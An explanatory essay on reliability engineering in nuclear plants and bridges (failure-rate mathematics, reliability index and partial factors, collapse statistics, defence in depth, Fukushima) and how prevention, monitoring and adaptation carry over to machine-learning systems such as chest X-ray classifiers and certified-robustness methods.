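# Failure prevention, monitoring and adaptation: reliability engineering in nuclear plants and civil structures, and what carries over to learned systems

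## What the three phases are and where they come from

Reliability engineering is the study of how likely a product or system is to keep working, and how its designers and operators can improve those odds. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the theory to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who used it to calculate profitable premiums. Engineers now apply it to everything from memory chips to nuclear power plants and bridges.

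Much of what engineers do to keep a plant or bridge working falls into three phases. Prevention is the work in design and construction that makes failures unlikely. Monitoring is the search for failures and deterioration while the system is in use. Adaptation is repairing, updating, restricting or retiring the system based on monitoring and experience. In *Tutorial* (2019), a short paper for a conference session on safe and reliable machine learning, Suchi Saria and Adarsh Subbaswamy proposed much the same scheme for systems that learn from data.

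### Reliability, failure and the bathtub curve

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated time under stated conditions. A pump's reliability therefore depends on the flow it must deliver, the number of hours it must run, and the temperature of the water. A failure is the loss of the intended function, so someone has to define that function. NIST leaves the definition to the reliability engineer and the customer, and in its statistics a lethal breakage and a slight drift in a machine setting count equally as failures if both meet the definition.

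The mathematics starts from F(t), the probability that a new unit fails by time t. The reliability function is the complement, R(t) = 1 − F(t). The failure rate h(t) concerns only the survivors: it is the rate at which units still working at time t fail in the next instant. Dividing the density of failures f(t), which is the derivative of F(t), by the surviving fraction gives

h(t) = f(t) / R(t) = −d ln R(t) / dt.

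If the failure rate is a constant λ, integrating this gives

R(t) = exp(−λt).

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560*, a technical letter on ageing equipment, describes this exponential form as the most commonly used distribution in reliability analysis. The mean time to failure is 1/λ, but most units fail before then. With λ = 0.01 per hour, the mean life is 100 hours, and the chance of surviving that long is exp(−1), or about 37%. Because the failure rate is constant, a unit that has run for ten years has the same chance of lasting another hour as a new one, so there is no benefit in replacing it on a schedule.

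The failure rates of many mechanical and electronic products follow a bathtub-shaped curve as the products age. The rate starts high and falls steeply over some weeks or months. IEEE's *Early Life*, a reference page on electronic components, attributes these early failures to processing, assembly or handling defects activated by operating stress, rather than to accumulated wear. The rate then stays flat for a long period in which failures are random, and the exponential formula applies only during this period. Eventually materials wear out and the rate climbs. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers leaves early failures out of its method because the equipment in its major rehabilitation projects is usually old enough to be in the flat period or past it.

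Wear-out needs a different formula, commonly the Weibull distribution, R(t) = exp(−(t/α)^γ), where α sets the time scale and γ the shape. Setting γ = 1 gives the constant failure rate again, and a γ above 1 gives a rate that rises with age. NIST gives the example of a car fuel pump with γ = 1.5 and α = 8,000 hours. At 800 hours of use a year, about 30% of such pumps fail within five years. How to prevent failures depends on which phase a component is in. A trial run before delivery can catch early failures, while scheduled replacement makes sense only against wear-out.

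### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and a system can have either safety or reliability without the other. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes a self-driving car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, so the gap never drops below two metres and the car registers no problem. The car has performed its specified function, perhaps on every trip so far, but only the pedestrian's reflexes prevented a violation.

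The opposite case is a reactor whose protection system shuts it down at every doubtful sensor reading. It is an unreliable source of electricity and its owner will lose money, but the fuel stays undamaged (though each sudden shutdown places some demand on the cooling equipment).

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates safety from reliability when scoring AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The overall reliability score excludes safety because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average score.

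### The scheme of 2019

Saria and Subbaswamy wrote that machine learning lacked a framework for reasoning about failures and their potentially catastrophic effects, whereas traditional engineers had been forced to consider safety in applications "from building a bridge to managing a nuclear power plant". They said nothing more about either field. Their source for reliability engineering was a general textbook, and they took three principles from the discipline: failure prevention, failure identification and reliability monitoring, and maintenance.

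Most of the paper is about prevention, and it sorts the sources of failure into four categories. One is bad or inadequate data. A training set may have too few examples of some group of people, so that accuracy is poor for them even though the average looks good. The data may also not contain the information needed, as when developers try to predict behavioural traits from photographs of faces.

Models can also fail when the environment changes between training and use. The usual remedies at the time needed samples from the new environment, but those samples may not exist when developers train the model. Saria and Subbaswamy preferred to draw a causal graph of how the data arise, mark the parts likely to change, and build a model whose predictions do not depend on those parts.

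Errors can also come from the model. Its assumptions may be wrong, as when developers fit a straight line to a curved relationship or treat neighbouring places as independent samples. It may also be fragile, so that noise too faint for a person to see makes it mislabel, with high confidence, an image it had labelled correctly. The last source of error is poor reporting, which lets users use a model for purposes its makers never intended.

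On monitoring, Saria and Subbaswamy mainly discuss checking individual predictions and rejecting those that look untrustworthy. They give maintenance a single paragraph and call it "a largely open area". They ask how to detect that a model needs an update, and how to update it without losing what it had learned or creating feedback loops. They cover only supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, so the agents of 2026 fall well outside their scope.

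The three phases are their selection from the discipline, not an official division of nuclear or civil engineering, and others have divided the same material differently. Dietterich lists twelve steps in traditional safety engineering, from defining the scope of the system to certification, with maintenance and monitoring combined in one step. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control and identified four properties: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measured 15 models against these properties and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) come closest to the three phases in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, which describes a life cycle that runs from defining failures and operating conditions through testing to monitoring, response and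 governance.

The main reason to use the three phases is convenience. They sort engineering practices by when they take place, and a developer can ask whether each practice has an equivalent in machine learning.

"Adaptation" is a broader name for the third principle, which Saria and Subbaswamy call maintenance and define as fixing or addressing failures when they occur. Engineers also lower the weight limit on a bridge that has not failed, modify a reactor because of an accident at another plant, and sometimes close a structure permanently. Dietterich takes a similarly broad view when he borrows the safety researcher David Woods's description of a resilient system as "poised to adapt" and adds that design is never finished.

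### Why reactors and bridges

Reactors and bridges are useful to compare because their owners can learn different things about them. A reactor's safety depends on equipment that is idle most of the time, such as emergency pumps and diesel generators. An occasion on which this equipment has to perform its function is called a demand. An idle pump can be broken without any outward sign, but operators can test it by starting it. Many plants also have similar pumps, so their operators can pool what they learn.

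A bridge offers much less of this. Its main girders carry load all the time, so none sits on standby where engineers could test it by switching it on. Even bridges built from standard drawings differ in ground, traffic and weather, which makes each one close to unique, and engineers rarely get to test a real bridge to failure.

The difference matters because engineers need failures to prove reliability, and a very reliable product hardly ever fails, which NIST describes as a paradox. The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures observed and hardly at all on the number of units tested. A test in which 5 of 10 units fail gives more information than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. Over the years, operators of a reactor fleet can record enough cases of pumps failing to start to estimate a failure rate. Engineers can't collect such data on the collapse of one particular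 bridge, so they have to reason from its materials and loads.

### Learned systems and distribution shift

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by its designers. *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications* (Xu and Saleh, 2020) illustrates this with a table of thousands of helicopters that lists each one's maximum take-off weight and number of engines (the inputs, X) and the diameter of its main rotor (the output, Y). Training means using these recorded pairs to estimate the unknown function that connects X to Y. The estimate can then predict the rotor diameter of a helicopter outside the table. An image classifier works on the same principle, with pixels as X, a diagnosis as Y and millions of adjustable numbers relating the two.

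The estimate is good only to the extent that later cases resemble the recorded ones. Dietterich points out that learning theory gives statistical guarantees for inputs from the same distribution as the training data, but if actual use concentrates on a region that the data covered poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large. Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. In medical imaging, according to *Noise Injection* (2025), it can come from patient demographics, disease prevalence, equipment or institutional protocols. Although a trained network does not physically wear out, its performance can decline over the years because its inputs change.

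Saria and Subbaswamy took their example of such a shift from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

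The 2019 tutorial describes a model from one hospital that did significantly worse at two other hospital networks. The original results were more mixed, with internal performance better than external performance in three of five comparisons. Models trained at a single source did worse on each other's images but showed no significant drop on images from Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia and the margins of error were wide.

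The internal score was high because the hospital an image came from was a strong clue to whether it showed pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that ranked images only by their hospital of origin reached an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images. A network could also identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of these images, helped by the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

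Zech and colleagues tested whether networks exploited this by training them on groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. With an even split, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the cases from Mount Sinai, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641, so a developer who looked only at the internal test would have picked the network that did worse in Indiana.

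These networks are now old, but the problem persists. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that every architecture it compared performed consistently poorly on outside datasets, and that the size of the drop depended more on the pair of datasets than on the network. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), on a system for Thai hospitals, also describes frequent degradation, and cites earlier work by the same group in which local adaptation closed much of the gap. There is less evidence on foundation models, which learn from very large datasets before developers fit them to a task. *From Adults to Children* (2026) says their behaviour under a shift from adult to child X-rays "remains poorly characterized".

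### The phases as a loop

Design assumptions connect the three phases. A bridge designer assumes a heaviest truck, a reactor designer assumes some probability that the emergency pump will start, and the developer of an X-ray classifier assumes that next year's images will resemble last year's. Each assumption identifies something to monitor: traffic weight, pump test results, and the mix of scanners and patients. For known hazards, Dietterich says that designers put a safety margin around each hazardous state, and that the design should then include sensors that detect when the system enters that margin.

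Monitoring in turn shows when to adapt. If trucks are heavier than the designer assumed, engineers have reason to strengthen the bridge or restrict its traffic before anything cracks. Dietterich recommends that operators count anomalies and near misses for this purpose, because these can reveal a new kind of failure before it harms anyone.

Adaptation leads back to prevention because a changed system rests on assumptions that nobody has yet checked in use. Pan and colleagues treat retraining a model as a repair and hold that evidence of reliability expires when the model, the documents it draws on or its software tools change. Whoever makes the change has to retest the parts it affects.

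The weak point of the loop is an assumption that nobody knows they have made. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive held the emergency images in inverted colours, with air appearing white. A network could tell the two departments apart without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Zech and colleagues discovered the difference in scanners only afterwards, when they checked the images by hand.

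## Designing with a margin

A designer has to design a beam before anyone knows the heaviest load it will carry or exactly how strong it will be once built. Design codes for buildings and bridges therefore require a margin between strength and load. Code writers base the size of this margin on the probability of failure they are willing to accept.

### One beam

A limit state is the boundary beyond which a structure no longer meets a stated requirement. The requirement need not concern collapse. According to *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, by Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, reliability in these European design standards covers safety, serviceability and durability. A floor that sags enough to crack the ceiling below has passed a limit state even if it would never fall down.

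For strength, the simplest limit state is

g = R − S,

where R is the resistance, meaning the most the beam can carry, and S is the load effect, meaning what the load does to the beam. The beam fails when g is negative. Neither R nor S is known exactly, so engineers give each a probability distribution.

Suppose R and S are bending moments in kilonewton-metres. The largest load effect in a year has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 25. The resistance has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 30. If both follow normal distributions and are independent, g is also normal, with

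mean of g = 300 − 150 = 150

standard deviation of g = √(30² + 25²) = 39.05.

The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between the mean of g and zero, here 150 / 39.05 = 3.84. The chance that a normal variable falls at least that far below its mean is Φ(−3.84), or about 6 in 100,000 per year, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Reliability*, a chapter of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) model code, defines the index in general as β = −Φ⁻¹(P), where P is the probability of failure, so the same conversion works however P was calculated.

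The beam is on average twice as strong as it needs to be, but that ratio alone is a poor measure of its safety. If the material were more variable, so that the standard deviation of the resistance was 60 instead of 30, the ratio would still be two, but the index would fall to 2.31 and the beam would have about a 1 in 95 chance of failing each year.

The failure probability also depends on the shape of the distributions. Yearly maximum loads often follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the normal. If the load on the original beam follows a Gumbel distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the failure probability rises to about 8 in 10,000, some 13 times the first result. Engineers seldom have enough data to settle which tail is right, because such extreme loads are very rare. JCSS therefore asks them to calculate with standardised types of distribution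 and to test any other type against observations. So a β of 3.84 partly reflects these conventions, and two values of β are comparable only if they were calculated under the same ones.

### Partial factors

Few designers ever do this sum. In *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making* (Köhler, 2020), a discussion note on how codes set their targets, the everyday method goes by the name of semi-probabilistic design. The designer starts from characteristic values, which are cautious reference figures for strength and load. Dividing the characteristic resistance by one partial factor and multiplying the characteristic load effect by another gives the design values:

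R_d = R_k / γ_M and E_d = γ_E · E_k.

The design passes if R_d is at least as large as E_d.

Suppose a code sets the characteristic resistance of the example beam at 250.7, which 95% of such beams exceed, and the characteristic load effect at 191.1, which the load stays below in 95% of years. If the beam fails, strength and load most likely meet at about 211.5, which is 88.5 below the mean resistance and 61.5 above the mean load effect. The resistance lies farther from its mean because it is more uncertain. The partial factors that bring both characteristic values to this point are γ_M = 250.7 / 211.5 = 1.185 and γ_E = 211.5 / 191.1 = 1.107. A designer who applies them to this beam gets a β of 3.84 without having to calculate it.

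These two factors are exact for only one beam, but a code has to cover many materials, spans and kinds of load, so code writers calibrate the factors. They define a class of structures and the ways they can fail, and choose a target β. They calculate the β that a set of factors gives across sample designs from the class, and adjust the factors until the results are close to the target. As Köhler points out, a broader class makes a rule more widely usable but less accurate for each structure, which is why codes allow a full probability calculation for unusual designs.

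Researchers disagree about how close the results come to the target. Meinen and Steenbergen, in *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design*, calculated the reliability of many structural elements designed with the Eurocode factors. To make reliability more uniform, they recommended a lower factor on self-weight for materials that vary little, and a slightly higher one on wind and snow loads. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, found that the wind and snow maps of several European countries already contain inflated values. Designs met the recommended targets once they counted this extra safety. Ignoring it made higher factors seem necessary, but they considered such an increase unjustified and wasteful of material.

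The disagreement is less about β than about whether the margin is in the load factor or the wind map. A country with accurate wind maps may need the higher factor, while a country whose maps overstate wind speeds already has some margin in them. Correcting a map can therefore make new buildings less safe, unless whoever sets the factor accounts for the margin that the old error provided.

### How much failure to accept

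JCSS's *Target Reliability* recommends values of β for limit states that involve collapse or similar loss of strength. These values apply to a period of one year and depend on the consequences of failure and the cost of making the structure safer.

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (about 1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (5 in 10,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
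| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (5 in 1,000,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (5 in 1,000,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1,000,000) |

The column for minor consequences covers silos and farm buildings, the middle column covers offices and apartment buildings, and the last covers main bridges, hospitals and theatres. JCSS treats the middle value, 4.2, as the target for the most common design situation. An element that would break suddenly needs a higher β than one that gives some warning. For lasting damage that only affects use, the targets drop to between 1.3 and 2.3, which correspond to yearly probabilities of about 10% and 1%.

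The example beam falls short of the target β of 4.2. If the standard deviation of its resistance stays at 10% of the mean, the beam needs a mean resistance of 321 to reach the target. About 7% more strength therefore cuts the yearly failure probability from 6 in 100,000 to a little over 1 in 100,000. Small additions of material greatly reduce the calculated risk, and by the same arithmetic, small errors in β are serious. If β is overestimated by 5%, the most that JCSS allows for an approximate method, the actual failure probability can be more than twice the intended one.

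JCSS derives its values from cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures. Köhler sets out the reasoning as an optimisation. The expected total cost includes the cost of construction, which rises as the designer adds strength, and the expected cost of failures, which falls. The cheapest design is the one at which another unit of strength would cost as much as the failure losses it prevents. Where lives are at risk, Köhler also requires the designer to keep adding strength for as long as it saves lives at a price society is willing to pay.

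The JCSS targets apply to structures "as designed (not as built)" and exclude failures from human error, ignorance or non-structural causes. Köhler argues for leaving out human error because the best value of p depends on how fast the failure probability falls as p rises, and hardly at all on the total probability. If gross mistakes, such as misreading a drawing, added a yearly failure probability of 1 in 10,000 whatever the beam's thickness, a structure designed to the common target would fail about eleven times as often as calculated. Thickening the beam would still be a poor use of money, because it would not prevent the extra failures.

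The argument depends on Köhler's stated assumption that extra strength has little effect on whether a mistake leads to collapse. Sometimes that will be false, because a generous margin can absorb a modest error. Either way, the targets are useful for choosing a design but are poor forecasts of how many structures will collapse.

### What bridge collapses show

The recorded collapse rate is far higher than the targets. In 2015, Cook and colleagues used 25 years of records from one US state transportation department to estimate that about 1 bridge in 4,700 fails each year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 6,900 to 1 in 2,700. Nationwide, that would mean about 128 failures a year. The rate corresponds to a β of about 3.5 and is about 20 times the most common JCSS target and 40 times the normal target for main bridges.

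*Identifying Characteristics of Bridges Vulnerable to Hydraulic Hazards Using Bridge Failure Data* (Wirkijowski and Moon, 2020) reports that water caused over half the bridge failures in the largest US database, and cites Cook and colleagues for a yearly rate of 1.52 in 10,000 for hydraulic collapses alone. A flood can knock a bridge down directly or cause scour, the removal of sediment around its foundations. *When bridges collapse* (Jordan, 2017) reports that scour caused 16 and floods 13 of the 35 collapses that Flint and colleagues analysed.

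A thicker girder does not protect a bridge from losing its foundation in a flood. The load model for floods has also been too simple. US risk assessments generally assume that a bridge may collapse in a 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. Bridgeweb reports that Flint and colleagues found this assumption underestimates the risk because it leaves out much of the range of stream flows that can cause a collapse. Wirkijowski and Moon found similar evidence when they compared failures with the peak flow at gauges in the same watershed and county. Of 94 failures, 52 coincided with floods of the 25-year to 100-year class, but 21 coincided with floods of only the 5-year or 10-year class. None of the gauges was at a failed bridge, so the flow there may have been higher or lower.

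Engineers had not reliably identified the vulnerable bridges either. Wirkijowski and Moon matched 125 hydraulic failures in three states to the last federal record before each failure. Only 18% of the failed bridges were rated "scour critical", the class for unstable foundations, while 25% were in the most stable class. Scour-critical bridges make up roughly 10% of bridges over water in those states, so the rating had some predictive value, but it missed most of the failures.

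Cook and colleagues found no construction era whose bridges were especially prone to failure. They concluded that changes in design specifications and maintenance rules did not appear to have lowered failure rates significantly. *Comparison of the collapse frequency and the probability of failure of bridges* (2019), which combines many studies of collapses, is much more favourable. It reports that collapse frequencies have fallen to their lowest level today, meet current safety targets for dead load and traffic, and agree well with the failure probabilities calculated for real bridges.

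Both conclusions can be argued because they rest on different comparisons. Partial factors handle dead load and traffic best, but the 2019 study identifies accidental loads, such as floods, as the main cause of collapse. A code can therefore meet its target for traffic while rivers undermine foundations as often as before. Calculated probabilities for existing bridges also aren't directly comparable with a target for new designs. The US database counts partial collapses that endanger people as failures, which raises the rate, but states report voluntarily and some omit failures, which lowers it.

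Cook and colleagues had 25 years of failures from a single state, and the upper end of their confidence interval is about 2.6 times the lower, so their data could easily miss a moderate improvement over time. The 2019 study is broader but mixes records of different quality. The evidence supports partial factors as a defence against the loads they were designed for, but it does not support reading a bridge's calculated β as the chance that the bridge will collapse.

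### Certified robustness

For a learned system such as an image classifier, the closest equivalent of a load is a change in the input. A sensor may add noise, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or an attacker may alter the picture. Resistance is the amount of change the classifier can take before its answer changes. Saria and Subbaswamy treat sensitivity to small disturbances and shifts in environment as separate problems, since a model corrected for a shift can still be fragile. Researchers have developed a different remedy for each.

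The remedy for small disturbances is a certificate: a proof that the answer stays the same for every input within a certain distance of the one received. Take a network that gives each X-ray x a score f(x), and reports pneumonia if the score is positive. Suppose its designers can prove that moving the image by a distance d changes the score by at most K times d. The answer cannot flip until the score reaches zero, and for that the score has to change by |f(x)|. Every image within the radius

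|f(x)| / K

therefore gets the same answer. With a score of 0.6 and a K of 2, the radius is 0.3. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the colour values of the image.

Proving a small K is difficult. Multiplying the bounds of the layers gives a bound for the whole network, but the product can be far larger than the true value. Ten layers with a bound of 1.5 each give a K of about 58, which shrinks the radius in the example to 0.01. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building the network from operations that never increase distances, so K is 1 for any number of layers.

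They tested networks of up to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs that systems sort into categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the answer is correct and provably stays the same under any change to the image within a given radius. Their best certified accuracy was 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. A second network, trained for a radius of 1, reached 22.4%.

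Randomized smoothing, the main alternative, gives larger certified radii at the price of absolute certainty. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random normal noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half, it holds within a radius of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. If a wrong vote on a noisy copy counts as a failure, the probability of failure is 1 − p, and the radius is σ times the reliability index β.

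Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let a second network choose the noise level for each image. On ImageNet they certified 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at a radius of 1 and 17.0% at a radius of 2. An existing system with σ fixed at 0.5 did slightly better at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 but certified nothing at a radius of 2, because they estimated p from 10,000 noisy copies. Even if every copy gets the same answer, they can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ, or 1.6 when σ is 0.5. Proving a high β for a smoothed classifier takes many trials, much as proving a low failure rate takes a manufacturer many tests. On a smaller set of images, certifying one image took 22.58 seconds with the new method and 14.07 seconds with ordinary smoothing.

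These certificates have an advantage over the partial factors used in beam design because each applies to a particular decision rather than a whole class of structures. Certificates of the first kind also hold for the worst disturbance within the radius, so they need no assumption about which disturbances are likely.

### Models that ignore a shift

A certificate does not protect against a change of hospital, because the new images may lie far outside the radius. For this problem, Saria and Subbaswamy proposed using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to build predictors that remain stable under such shifts.

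The pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues show how it could work. A developer would draw an arrow from the hospital to pneumonia, because the two main hospitals had very different shares of sick patients. Another arrow would run from the hospital to the image, because the hospital's scanners and metal tokens affect the image, and a third from pneumonia to the image, because the disease changes how the lungs look. The developer would then mark the arrows likely to change elsewhere, such as the one from hospital to pneumonia. The marked graph specifies the changes under which predictions must remain sound. An algorithm determines which parts of the process to model, and the developer can fit those parts with any method, including neural networks, before combining them into a prediction.

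The odds that an image shows pneumonia are 0.52 to 1 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 to 1 at the NIH. A network that recognises the hospital can therefore give the same lungs about 43 times higher odds of pneumonia at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. This adjustment is sensible at those two hospitals but may be badly wrong at a third. A shift-stable model would rely on how pneumonia alters the lungs and ignore any signs of the hospital that the scanner leaves in the image.

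A model protected this way gives up a clue that works where it was trained, so it will often score lower there. The protection also covers only the arrows that someone thought to mark. A graph drawn before anyone noticed the different scanners at Mount Sinai could easily have left them out. Bridge codes that underestimate scour have a similar weakness because their margin is in the wrong place.

### Where the comparison fails

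Engineers can calculate the reliability index β for a beam because they have agreed on how to describe its loads, using wind maps, traffic records and standard distributions, however imperfect. Developers of learned systems usually have no agreed description of the inputs. Saria and Subbaswamy note that a model's deployment environment may be unspecified or may not exist yet. Without a distribution of disturbances, nobody can convert a certified radius into a yearly probability of failure.

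A worst-case certificate does not need a distribution, but someone still has to decide how large a disturbance it should cover. JCSS ties its targets to the consequences of failure and the cost of safety. Hu and colleagues chose radii of 36/255 and 1 because researchers commonly use them with the two kinds of certificate. These radii let researchers compare methods, but they do not establish which radius a hospital needs. Saria and Subbaswamy suggested that developers report the shifts they considered and any certificates of robustness, which would at least give users the equivalent of a stated design load.

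A larger margin can also make a network worse at its ordinary task, whereas a thicker beam costs more but still carries everyday traffic. When Hu and colleagues trained for the larger radius, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 57.0% to 41.0%. Even the more accurate network mislabelled 43% of ordinary test images, and a larger certified radius does not correct a wrong answer.

The most basic problem is that the distance between two images is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, brightening a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by 0.01 moves it a distance of about 3.9. That is well outside every radius quoted above, yet hardly anyone would notice the change. Turning a single black pixel white moves the image only 1.7. That is usually harmless too, but in a coarse scan of a prescription the pixel could be the decimal point that separates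 a dose of 1.5 from a dose of 15. A certificate of radius 2 on that scan would guarantee the same answer for both doses, so the answer would be wrong for one of them. A larger bending moment in the same direction always brings a beam closer to failure, but a larger pixel distance does not always mean a larger change in meaning.

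## Independent layers and shared causes of failure

A margin protects only against loads the designer anticipated. Nuclear engineers therefore assume that any single protection may fail, and they put others behind it. They call this defence in depth, a phrase from the trench warfare of the First World War. According to *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the engineers of the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, spoke of "lines of defense". One of these was a backup shutdown device whose use would have destroyed the reactor. In 1965 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission applied the term "defence in depth" to civilian reactors.

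A second layer helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first, but hardly at all if whatever disables one also disables the other.

### The five levels

*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, divides the protection of a reactor into five levels. Each comes into play when the one before it fails.

| Level | Purpose | Example |
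|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Coolant pipes of proven material, with a margin of strength |
| 2 | Detect failures and return the plant to normal | An automatic limit on reactor power |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Emergency pumps that supply water after a coolant pipe breaks |
| 4 | Control more severe accidents and limit releases | A filtered vent that relieves pressure in the containment |
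| 5 | Protect the public after a large release | Evacuation and controls on food |

The first four levels mostly protect four physical barriers around the radioactive material: the fuel, its metal cladding, the boundary of the coolant system and the containment. The IAEA gives priority to prevention because equipment generally performs worse, and less predictably, once a plant leaves its normal state. It also does not accept having several layers as a reason to run the plant without one of them, or a good emergency plan as an excuse for a weak design.

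Independent levels are not always feasible. If the steel vessel that holds the reactor core burst suddenly, no other equipment could do its job. Engineers compensate with better materials, regular inspection and larger margins, as they do for a bridge girder that has no substitute.

### Redundancy and diversity

Within a level, designers usually have to satisfy the single-failure criterion, which means showing that a safety system can still do its job after any one of its components fails, along with anything else that failure disables. If one pump can deliver enough cooling water, the plant needs at least two, each with its own valves and power supply, because a faulty shared valve could stop both. Engineers call each complete set of equipment a train. Some countries also require designers to assume that another train is out for repair, so the plant needs a third.

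The criterion is easy to apply because an engineer can check the drawings component by component. But it doesn't account for how likely each failure is, and a design can pass even if one fire or one maintenance mistake would disable every train.

A second identical pump provides redundancy. Diversity means reaching the same end by different means, as when a plant has one pump driven by an electric motor and another driven by steam from the reactor. Redundancy is enough against chance faults, such as a worn bearing in one pump. The IAEA calls for physical separation or structural protection against fire and flood, and for diversity against errors in design, manufacture or maintenance. These remedies are not interchangeable, because a technician who misreads the manual can set two identical pumps wrongly even if they are in different buildings, and a fire can destroy two different pumps in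 the same room.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Let Q be the probability that one train fails on a demand, and let c be the common-cause fraction, the share of its failures that also disable its duplicates. The probability that two trains fail together is

cQ + [(1 − c)Q]².

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers independent failures that happen to coincide. If each train fails on 1 demand in 100 and c is zero, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. If c is 5%, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is 0.00009, so both fail on about 6 demands in 10,000.

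Adding a third identical train turns the squared term into a cube, so independent failures almost never coincide. The shared term does not change, so all three trains still fail together on about 5 demands in 10,000, compared with only 1 in a million if they were fully independent. Adding more trains can't reduce the probability below cQ, but lowering c can. Halving c to 2.5% in the two-train system reduces the joint failure probability to about 3.5 in 10,000, a bigger improvement than adding the third train.

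This model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every duplicate. Some real causes would disable two trains and spare the third, so the extra train may improve reliability more than the formula predicts. The value of c is also hard to estimate because shared failures are rare, and this limits the accuracy of event and fault trees, which combine failure probabilities for a whole plant. The IAEA lists common-cause effects among those that probabilistic methods handle poorly, and it wants designers to limit them through rules such as separation.

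Independence also makes reliability easier to prove. The IAEA notes that with several independent layers, each one can be moderately reliable, so it fails often enough for engineers to estimate its failure rate from experience. If the layers share causes of failure, multiplying their separate failure rates no longer gives the right answer, and engineers need direct evidence of how often all the layers fail together, which is rare.

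### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off all outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The three operating reactors shut down, and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, which its owner had prepared for one of about 6 metres. Water flooded generators and electrical switchgear in the basements, as well as batteries at some of the reactors. Units 1 to 4 lost all alternating current, and the fuel in units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

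The plant had redundancy, because each reactor had more than one generator. It also had some diversity, because most of the generators needed seawater for cooling but a few were air-cooled. Two of the air-cooled generators, which served units 2 and 4, stayed above the water in a separate building, but they could not power the reactors because the flood had reached the switchgear that carried their power. At unit 6, an air-cooled generator and its switchgear survived, and operators used them to cool units 5 and 6.

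In 1996 the IAEA warned that a flood could both cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it. Engineers at Fukushima knew the principle of independent layers, but their separate pieces of equipment all depended on the same estimate of maximum tsunami height, so a second generator in the next basement gave no protection if that estimate was wrong.

### Alternative load paths

Bridge engineers do something similar with alternative load paths, which let the load reach the ground by another route if a member breaks. A deck on four girders can shift the load from a broken girder to its neighbours, while a deck on two girders has few such routes.

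Suppose four of the example beams from the previous section share a load equally, and one breaks. Each remaining beam now carries a third more. Its reliability index falls from 3.84 to 2.23, and its probability of failing within a year rises from about 6 in 100,000 to about 1.3 in 100. That risk is too high for a new bridge under any code, but it gives the owner a good chance of closing the road in time. The real figures would be worse, because the nearest beams take more than an equal share and a sudden break adds a jolt. When a beam fails, its neighbours always have to carry its load, but a pump failure does not necessarily put more strain on a standby pump.

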